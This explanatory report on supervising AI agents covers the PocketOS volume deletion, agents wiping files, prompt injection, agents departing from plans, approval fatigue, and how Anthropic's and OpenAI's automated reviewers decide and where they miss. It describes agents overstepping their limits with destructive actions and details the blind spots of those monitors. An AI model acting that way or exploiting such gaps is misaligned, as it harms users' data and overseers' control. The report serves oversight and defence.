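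Crane and Railway disagree about how limited a Railway token could be. Crane wrote that every token could in effect do anything. Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, for a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. A token for staging alone could not have been used on the live database. But Crane needed his token for managing domains, and Abdelwahab lists none that covers only one type of action, apart from permissions meant for other companies' apps. So even a careful customer who chose the narrowest token for managing the live system's domains might have got one that could also delete its data.

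Even an agent with its own identity and a tightly restricted account could have used the token in the file, because it was a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. NIST points to existing techniques that tie a token to its rightful holder, which would have prevented this.

Crane was at his computer when the agent deleted the volume. He told Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he wondered, "Wait, what just happened?" when texts about failing systems started arriving on his phone. To stop the agent, he would have had to notice one request among many and react within seconds. He would also have had to know that a token for domains could delete storage, and to recognise which volume the agent was about to delete, even though Aquino reports that the volume had the same name in staging and production. An approval prompt would have given him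 more time, but not this knowledge. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, he lacked both epistemic access and causal power.

Later reports suggest that this was not an isolated event. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season of television. A person cannot check deletions at more than 400 files a second, so protections have to be in place before the agent starts work.

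### Prompt injection

Nobody was attacking PocketOS, but an agent may also do harm because somebody has tricked it. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads, such as a web page, email or invoice, to make it follow someone else's instructions. A language model receives both this material and its user's request as text, and has no completely reliable way to tell instructions from information. An invoice might contain a line telling the agent to pay a different account.

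*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists the hijacking of an agent's goals as the first risk. Its example is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an office assistant leak data without its user noticing.

Developers train models to ignore such text, and they scan incoming material for it. Training can help a great deal. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, with permission checks off and no additional safeguards. The attacks succeeded on average 0.09 percent of the time against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test left out protections that both companies build into their own browser tools. The attacks had also been tuned to an older Claude model, so attacks tuned to the model being targeted might succeed more often. Even at a 0.09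 percent success rate, about nine in 10,000 attempts would succeed.

An injection causes damage only if it misleads the agent and the agent is able to carry out the injected instructions. Detection and training reduce the chance that the agent is misled, while narrow access limits what a misled agent can do, even if nobody notices the attack. SpruceID, a digital-identity company, made this argument in its comments to NIST. If the invoice agent can pay only accounts on a list that it cannot edit, the line in the invoice will not get the fraudster any money. Similarly, an agent that can read confidential contracts but has no way to send anything out of the company cannot leak them.

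The attacker can still misuse whatever access is left. The invoice agent could pay a genuine supplier twice, for example. The limits also make an agent less useful even when nobody is attacking. An assistant that can read email but not send any is much less useful than one that can do both. That loss is easier to accept because the same limits protect against honest mistakes like the one at PocketOS.

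### How people loosen the limits

People often remove limits once they start working with an agent. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code show that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands to run without a prompt. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Sixty-two percent had run the agent with permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

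Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5 percent of users allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed any code in a general programming language such as Python, which gives the agent about the same freedom. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule let the agent do nearly anything, and if not, about half did.

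Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was making an automated reviewer the default, so it had a reason to present the old permission prompts as a failure. Still, the numbers are counts of what people did, which makes them more reliable than a survey. Turning off the prompts may be sensible in a sandbox but is much riskier on a laptop that holds live credentials, and the numbers don't show how many of the unchecked sessions ran in a sandbox.

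These figures cover limits that interrupt people. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, fatigue with permission prompts was pushing engineers to bypass the checks altogether. A narrow token or a sandbox doesn't interrupt users as long as the work stays within bounds, so they are less tempted to remove it. But people can be just as careless when they set one up. Abdelwahab admits that the "path of least resistance" at Railway produced a token with more access than the work required.

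Default settings are important. Claude Code now ignores the broadest allow rules while its automated reviewer is on and restores them when the user switches to another mode. A deployer can also choose the setting for all its users, as Garner Health did for its 550 employees. Agents still need narrow credentials with either measure, because a command that passes every check runs with whatever access the agent has.

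### What the guidance asks for

Official advice on agents is recent and much of it is unfinished, but it largely agrees that their access should be limited. On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). According to the Directorate's summary, the agencies advise organisations to introduce agents gradually and keep them to low-risk tasks, with strict control of privileges, strong identity management, continuous monitoring and human oversight. Enterprise Security Tech, a trade publication, reports that the agencies also want each agent to have a distinct identity with narrow privileges.

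The agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. In a passage quoted by the AI company TinyFish, they recommend "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The PocketOS incident supports this advice, since a delayed deletion would have spared customers a weekend of disruption without anyone having to predict what the agent would do. The advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks is harder to follow. Crane thought he was following it, because the task was routine and took place in staging. The risk came from what the agent could reach, so a deployer has to assess the agent's access as well as its task.

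OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, published its 2026 list for agentic applications in December 2025. The ten risks include goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identities and privileges, and explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions. Descope, which sells identity software, quotes the recommended protection against privilege abuse: "short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens per task", with a separate identity for each agent. Descope concludes that every item on the list leads back to identity, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. OWASP also has a broader principle, "least agency", which the security company Aikido explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Under that principle, a deployer would first ask whether the invoice agent needs to make payments at all, or could prepare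 them for the clerk instead.

NIST has no finished guideline on agent identity yet. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents. Galluzzo (2026) noted in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The project is still collecting comments.

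In the meantime, the August post by NIST's Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo recommends steps that organisations can already take. They should give each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it, and stop sharing people's passwords with agents. They should also replace long-lived keys with short-lived, tightly scoped ones, and run local agents in a sandbox or a similarly hardened environment. Because agents may come across forgotten credentials, organisations also need to manage tokens properly across the whole enterprise, including those they never meant an agent to have, such as Crane's token for domains.

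Fisher and Galluzzo warn against making up for weak limits by asking a person to approve every new request for access. Users who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking, so their approvals no longer show that anyone took responsibility. One remedy they mention is a "flight plan" for the agent's actions, which a person can approve before the work begins.

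## Planning the work with the agent

Approving one "flight plan" is easier than answering dozens of separate requests, but someone has to write it first. The programmers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed wrote their plans with the agent. They put time into planning because a plan is easier to change than finished code, and because agreeing on the approach left them less to review and repair afterwards.

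### From a vague request to a plan

Suppose the accounts clerk asks an agent to "clean up the supplier list before the auditors come". The list has 2,400 records. Some are duplicates, and some belong to firms the company no longer uses.

The clerk first has to state the goal and the constraints. The auditors want one record per supplier and a complete payment history, and nobody may change bank details. The agent then reads the list, without altering it, and drafts a plan to merge records that share a tax number and delete suppliers with no orders for two years.

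Next, the clerk questions the draft. Programmers do this too. One who was interviewed asks agents questions like "why do you think we need two classes?" The clerk asks whether a shared tax number always means a duplicate, and remembers a haulage firm whose two branches share a number but use different bank accounts. Merging them could send money to the wrong branch. Deleting old suppliers would also destroy payment history that the auditors need. So the clerk edits the plan to require a matching bank account before any merger, and changes "delete" to "mark as inactive".

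They then split the job into parts that the clerk can test separately. Programmers do the same so that each part has few side effects and a mistake affects only a few files.

Finally, they decide when the agent will come back with questions. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes a team at the company that began by reviewing every decision its agents made and marking the ones that needed a person. The team then taught the agents to bring such decisions to people, and later to batch their questions and restate the background needed to answer them. This is a vendor's account of its own practice and includes no measurements, but the practice is easy to copy. The clerk's finished plan might look like this.

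| Part | What the agent does | How the clerk checks it | When the agent stops to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Saves a copy of the whole list | Opens the copy and counts the records | If any records are missing |
| Find | Lists likely duplicates and changes nothing | Looks for ten duplicates the clerk already knew about but did not mention | Once, with all the doubtful pairs together |
| Merge | Merges the pairs the clerk has confirmed | Compares the total of unpaid invoices before and after | If two records disagree about a payment |
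| Retire | Marks suppliers inactive after two years without an order | Searches for inactive suppliers with unpaid invoices | If a supplier still has a contract |

The clerk can check each part by counting or looking something up, without redoing the work. A plan to "remove duplicates and outdated entries" would have given the clerk nothing to compare the result with.

### Why plans are hard to write

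Programmers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they often don't know in advance how much detail an agent needs. One gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent may write code for exactly that route, when the programmer wanted a setting for how long the stop should last. But at some point, explaining the task in more detail takes more effort than the agent saves. Another participant keeps telling agents to use Python in projects where that seems obvious.

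Unspoken requirements are also hard to put into words. Experienced programmers expect code to be secure, fast and easy to maintain, which a human colleague would usually infer but an agent may not. One participant compared writing a prompt to constructing a coherent story in about 15 seconds. When the agent keeps misunderstanding, another participant stops describing the solution, writes the central piece of code by hand and leaves the rest to the agent.

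A draft helps because people can object to it. The clerk did not think of the haulage firm until the agent proposed a rule that would have merged the firm's branches. The agent can also help by asking questions, but only about gaps it has noticed. It may also make a consequential choice during a long task and never bring it to the user. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether a separate monitor can find such a choice and point the user to the evidence.

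### What plan rejections show

Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval but only 3 percent of its requests for permission to take a single action, according to figures Anthropic published when it made an automated reviewer the default in the tool. Anthropic presents this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more.

The two rejection rates do not establish that users judge plans more carefully than commands, though they may. A plan contains many decisions, and a user can reject it because of any one of them. If users object to 3 percent of decisions, whether in a plan or a command, they will reject a plan with 16 independent decisions about 39 percent of the time without judging it any more carefully than a command. Most permission requests also probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so even an attentive user would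 refuse few of them.

Anthropic does not say what counts as rejecting a plan. Users may have to reject a draft to get one small change, and if so, many rejections are just a normal part of writing a plan together. Comparing people's judgement properly would require knowing how often they reject bad plans and refuse bad commands.

The figures do show that users often send plans back before work begins, so approval is not automatic. Plan approval is therefore a useful point for human judgement, but it cannot replace checks on individual actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in a command, while someone shown every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Even if the clerk approves a good rule for merging suppliers, the agent could still merge the wrong two records.

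### Which decisions people keep

A much larger study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at who makes the decisions in coding sessions. It used a model to analyse about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run.

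On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. A written plan can bring the agent's share of the planning decisions, nearly a third, to the user's attention. The division of decisions also affected how many actions the agent took per message: about eight when the user made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions.

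The model also rated each user's knowledge of the task, as distinct from their programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can say exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. By the study's strictest measure, 15 percent of novices' sessions succeeded, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people rated intermediate or higher. This measure requires hard evidence in the session, such as passing tests, so it misses some real successes. By a looser measure, 77 percent of novices' sessions at least partly succeeded, compared with 91 to 92 percent for the more knowledgeable groups.

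When sessions ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19 percent of them with no code written, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. Working in software made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34 percent of the time on the strict measure, and people in other jobs succeeded 29 percent of the time.

This is encouraging for the clerk, who knows the suppliers but may not know how the database works. It does not prove that knowledge caused the success. Anthropic ruled out some other explanations by comparing sessions with similar tasks, values and subjects. But the model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of low expertise was that the agent tended to correct the user. A session that went badly for some other reason could therefore have made its user look like a novice. The researchers also could not see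 whether anyone used the work afterwards.

### An interface for joint planning

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that Microsoft researchers built around this kind of planning. The prototype, also called Magentic-UI, is open source and can browse the web, run code and handle files. When a user types in a task, an orchestrator first asks a question if the request is unclear. It then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in a message, or have the orchestrator write a new plan. Work starts only when the user accepts the plan. If the orchestrator later decides that it needs a new plan, the user must approve that one too.

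The researchers tested the system on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that can require web searches, files and calculations. Working alone, it completed 30.3 percent of them. With a simulated user that had extra information about each task, it completed 51.9 percent. With a simulated user that lacked this information but ran on a stronger model than the agents, it completed 42.6 percent.

These results are weaker evidence for joint planning than they seem. Both simulated users were language models, and the extra information included a plan a person had written for the task. The simulated users also helped when the agents got stuck, and supplied an answer when the system had none. The better-informed one did this in 18 percent of tasks, which could account for much of the improvement. Mozannar and colleagues consider the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because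 a real person can step in at any time. But that person may also be busy, or may not know how to solve the task.

They also watched 12 people use the system for about an hour each, on tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. Participants often edited the plan, usually to add their own preferences. Five found the plans wordy or thought single steps combined too many ideas, and two wanted the agent to ask several questions at once instead of interrupting repeatedly. One participant noticed that when the agent looked up the aquarium's prices, it had assumed the user was not a resident of Washington state, though nobody had told it either way.

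*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a later interface, built by some of the same researchers, that addresses this problem by explicitly stating the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. It is bad for a supervisor to become more confident without becoming more accurate. Listing assumptions saves time, but the person still has to know which ones are wrong.

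### Carrying out the work and judging it

If agents make most of the execution decisions, people need a way to judge the work without following every step. In a 2026 paper in *AI and Ethics*, Zhu, Lu and Ding propose splitting the work between the AI system and people. The system has "operative agency", meaning it carries out the task. People have "evaluative agency", meaning they verify the work, steer it and substitute their own decisions where necessary.

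Under this proposal, people need reasons they can compare with criteria from outside the model, such as a written policy or the standards of an expert in the field, rather than an explanation of what happens inside it. Zhu (2025), in *Innovation in Automated and AI-Driven Decision Making*, gives the example of assessing tenders and grant applications against criteria fixed in advance. An assessor can ask whether a bid meets a requirement without knowing how the model scored it.

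The proposal relies on checking work being easier than doing it, which is often true. Merging the supplier records by hand might take the clerk days, while comparing the total of unpaid invoices before and after the merge takes a minute. Zhu and colleagues therefore want developers to design outputs that people can check and contest without solving the whole problem again.

Omissions are harder to check. To be certain that the agent found every duplicate, the clerk would have to search the whole list again. A quicker test is to check whether the agent found the ten known duplicates. If these are typical, an agent that misses one duplicate in five would pass only about 11 percent of the time, but one that misses one in fifty would usually pass.

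People may also choose the wrong checks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected what agents had produced, but never obtained the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, though their success at finding defects varied widely. The division of labour can still stand, but the person judging the result won't necessarily judge it well. This is also a reason to choose the checks while planning, when the clerk can still ask what would go wrong if the agent misunderstood "duplicate" and what evidence would show it.

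### When the agent departs from the plan

An agent may show its supervisor a good plan and then do something else. Two recent studies suggest that this is common, though not always harmful.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four different models. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. Some models followed this closely, while others skipped steps or changed their order. One model often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy, which may have been sensible. Still, all four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, and repeating the plan every five steps improved their results. Plans that left out an important step led to worse results than having no plan, so a supervisor who edits a plan carelessly can do harm.

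In that study the plan came from the agent's standing instructions. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether three fairly small open models followed plans the models had written themselves. Depending on the model and the type of task, the agents carried out all the steps in the declared order in 12 to 68 percent of runs. They followed longer plans less often. On coding tasks, one model followed 22 percent of its plans with four or five steps, but only 6 percent of those with eight to ten. Even a harmless change of order counted as a failure.

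Oota and colleagues then used software to impose the type of plan that the model had chosen. Success rose from 48 to 92 percent on simulated household tasks and from 36 to 44 percent on coding tasks. Following the plan may not explain the whole gain, because the method that worked best on the household tasks tried several plans and kept the best result. An agent cannot safely do that when its actions are irreversible.

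The practical answer is to enforce the most important parts of a plan. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose declaring in advance where work must pause for a person, and having software outside the agent enforce those pauses. They have built a prototype, but the paper is mainly a design proposal.

For the supplier list, the company could give the agent an account that can read records but not change them until the clerk has confirmed the duplicates. Even then, the account should have no permission to delete records or alter bank details. The agent might still depart from the approved plan. Searching the list in a different order would do no harm, but the agent could also merge a pair that the clerk had not confirmed, unless the software checks each merge against the confirmed list. The clerk therefore needs to compare the activity log with the plan afterwards.

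## Approval of single actions by people and by automated reviewers

The agent has already changed the supplier records by the time the clerk compares the activity log with the plan. To prevent a wrong merger, someone has to check each merger when the agent requests it. Users of coding agents long did this kind of checking themselves. The agent showed an approval prompt and waited for the user's answer before acting.

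An automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person, now does much of this work. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* reports that Anthropic's version, called auto mode, began as a research preview for one type of customer. By 12 November 2026, it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how well people were answering the prompts.

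### What a prompt shows and what it leaves out

A coding agent's approval prompt usually shows only the command the agent wants to run. In the branch example, that might be a delete command with the pattern "feature/*", which matches every branch whose name starts with "feature/". To answer well, the user has to remember or look up which branches match, whether a colleague still needs one of them, whether anyone could restore them, and whether the request to "clean up old branches" covered them.

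*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information. Some commands were too complicated to follow, and some short ones were just as unclear. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it is approving a whole script that the prompt does not show.

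A more useful prompt would describe the action's effect, for example "Delete 14 branches on the team's server, three of which contain unmerged work." This gives the user something specific to object to, although the software has to work out those numbers first. Even then, the user needs to know things that no prompt contains. Crane would not have learned from a prompt naming the storage volume at PocketOS that the volume held live data.

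People make up for missing information with rules of thumb. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 98 percent were more willing to allow an action that only reads data. About three-quarters looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent looked harder at unexpected requests. These habits are sensible, but they work only if the person notices that a request is unusual.

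### How people answer prompts

In that survey, 48 percent of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, a figure Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee who read the requests and answered each by hand called it "really exhausting".

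Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many approval prompts. The usual evidence for it is that people approve almost everything. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93 percent in Claude Code when it introduced auto mode, and 97 percent in August 2026. A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are probably safe. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which does not get tired, approves about 99 percent of the requests it reviews.

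Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one type. The most common was access to the internet and connected tools (36 percent). Close review may not be needed when an agent is just looking something up, but it is harder to defend letting an agent read passwords or other sensitive files without it, as 21 percent often did.

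General carelessness does not explain this. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 percent approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. This gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear of more incidents and approve actions faster.

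Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed in a file, less often approved four of the riskier types of action without careful review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. The survey did not use a representative sample and could not show why. People used to looking at exact changes may also look at exact commands.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

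The study that Anthropic published when it made auto mode the default observed people's behavior instead of relying on their own accounts, as surveys do. The 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research firm, did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

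The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89.0 percent). Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table come from subtracting these numbers.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
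| **Reviewer allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a company had used both a person and an automated reviewer, and either could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6 percent). Adding a person to every decision would have raised detection by about half a percentage point.

The table also shows that these people were not an independent check on the reviewer. They refused 15 percent of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5 percent of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of six. Whatever made it hard for the model to recognise a command as dangerous seems to have made it hard for people too.

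Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, although people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could explain part of the drop. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue accounts for the smaller part of the problem, and shorter sessions would not have solved it.

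The comparison warrants caution. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it commissioned the study, including the choice of what counted as a clearly dangerous command. A reviewer does better on the kinds of danger its builders had in mind. The published results also omit how many harmless commands each side refused during the experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

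The testers were also working on somebody else's code in a test environment, so approving a deletion may have seemed harmless, or even part of the job. The day after the study came out, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted the argument about fatigue but noted that auto mode still let 11 percent of the commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks.

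### What a careful owner might do differently

The owner of a real system knows things the testers could not know. They may recognise the name of the live database, or remember that a colleague is halfway through a feature on a branch. They can also take time to check before approving an action. One practitioner Salerno and colleagues interviewed asks the agent why it wants to delete something and, if the answer is good, prefers to do the deletion personally. An owner can also list the files that match a pattern, or make a backup, before approving the deletion.

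People do refuse dangerous actions in real work, and Anthropic built one of its test sets partly from actions that its own employees had denied. So 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of how an attentive engineer would do on the company's main database. It may be a fair estimate of how a typical user does on an ordinary day, which is the comparison Anthropic was making. But high stakes don't guarantee attention. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers of systems whose failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

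Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These users had something at stake, which removes part of the objection to the experiment. But they had chosen their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they would shift if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode.

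People do much better when they understand what they are being asked to approve. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people who did not work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Every prompt described the action in ordinary words, including the recipient or the amount of money. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 60 percent of the overreaching actions.

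That is more than four times the testers' rate, but the two tasks were very different. Yan's participants made 18 decisions about actions most people have a view on, such as buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages. Their approvals also varied with the action in a way that makes some sense. Thirty of the 34 allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few people would mind. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

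Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review the agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. When the company's engineers introduced auto mode, they wrote that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

### How Anthropic's reviewer decides

The reviewer doesn't check most of a coding agent's actions. Anthropic explains that auto mode lets the agent read and search files without review, because these actions change nothing. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without review, where a programmer can usually see and reverse the changes. The reviewer checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

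The reviewer then works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, gives a single yes or no. If it finds nothing wrong, the action runs. If it flags the action, a slower check looks at the same material, reasons about it in writing and makes the final decision. The system therefore doesn't spend time and money reasoning about every routine action, such as listing files.

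The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not read the agent's explanations, because the agent might talk it into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also does not read the results of tool calls, such as the text of a web page, because someone may have planted instructions there. A separate scan looks for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

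If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent asks to cancel job 4117, a reviewer that isn't shown the results cannot tell whether 4117 came from a list of the user's jobs or belongs to somebody else. Under Anthropic's rules, the reviewer should therefore treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so it should not approve a guess at the right job. A request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them on the server, and "Can we fix this?" counts as a question that authorises nothing.

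When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over. If the agent is running with no user interface, the program stops instead. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to one more attempt, and an agent that keeps trying to do something dangerous eventually gets human attention.

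Auto mode never approves sending code or secrets to an untrusted outside destination, regardless of what the reviewer thinks the user wanted. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

In March 2026 Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions: 10,000 tool calls by employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

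| | Harmless real actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check makes the system far less annoying to use, but it also reverses some correct objections. Anthropic examined the overreaching actions that got through and found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the history of the shared code.

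The 17 percent represents about nine of only 52 actions, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic later had the safety company Apollo Research test the reviewer in a two-week pilot by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository is public, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Part of the retest used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement did not come only from memorising Apollo's examples.

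To see what the March rates mean in practice, suppose a team's agents take 10,000 actions in a month, 20 of which are dangerous. That proportion is invented, and the true one probably varies by team.

| Who decides | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 19 | 1 | 848 |
| Filter and slower check | 17 | 3 | 40 |
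| People who do as well as the 1,053 testers | 3 | 17 | Unknown |

The slower check lets through about two more dangerous actions but spares the team roughly 800 needless blocks. That trade-off looks good if the two actions delete scratch files and terrible if either deletes the customer database. The table counts all dangerous actions equally, but owners should weigh them by the harm they could do.

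Even the better arrangement produces 57 blocks, of which 40 are false alarms. If only two of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, there would still be about 40 false alarms and fewer than two correct blocks. A person who had to look at every block would soon learn that blocks are usually mistakes, so it helps that the agent responds to most of them by trying something else. Asking a person about all 10,000 actions would be much worse, because at five seconds each, the answers alone would take about 14 hours.

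The last row is based on different evidence from the others. The testers saw commands written to be clearly dangerous, while the 52 cases came from agents that were trying to help and went too far. People might do better or worse on those 52 cases.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI built a similar system for its coding agent, Codex, but the reviewer considers only requests to go beyond the sandbox in which the agent works. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the product, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the limits of the sandbox stay the same.

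Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval, but an automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Users therefore had to answer three requests instead of 720.

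| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it considers | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to leave the sandbox |
| What it reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Those, plus the agent's visible updates and the results of tool calls |
| After repeated blocks | A person takes over after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
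| Harmless or routine actions | Blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | Approved 99.1% of real requests |
| Overreaching actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of invented cases |

The last two rows do not show which product is better, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real, and the companies measured friction differently. OpenAI's approval rate also covers only the small share of actions that reached its reviewer.

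In OpenAI's example, the sandbox accounted for most of the drop in approval requests. OpenAI advises customers who see too many reviews to adjust the sandbox's boundary first, for instance by adding a folder that the agent regularly needs. But the reviewer never checks actions inside the sandbox, so the agent can destroy anything valuable there.

A Codex user can approve an action that the reviewer denied, but the approval covers only that exact action and one retry. The reviewer is told of the approval and can still refuse if the organisation's policy forbids the action. This lets the user correct a mistaken denial without granting standing permission. Trębacz and colleagues say that red-teamers, people and programs that deliberately attacked the system, sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands. They do not expect such a system ever to offer firm guarantees.

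### When the request does not say what is allowed

Tests by outside researchers have produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests made the goal clear but deliberately left the scope vague. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions that went too far. Some of the missed actions were edits to project files, which auto mode does not send to its reviewer. But the reviewer also missed 70 percent of the actions that went too far among those it did check.

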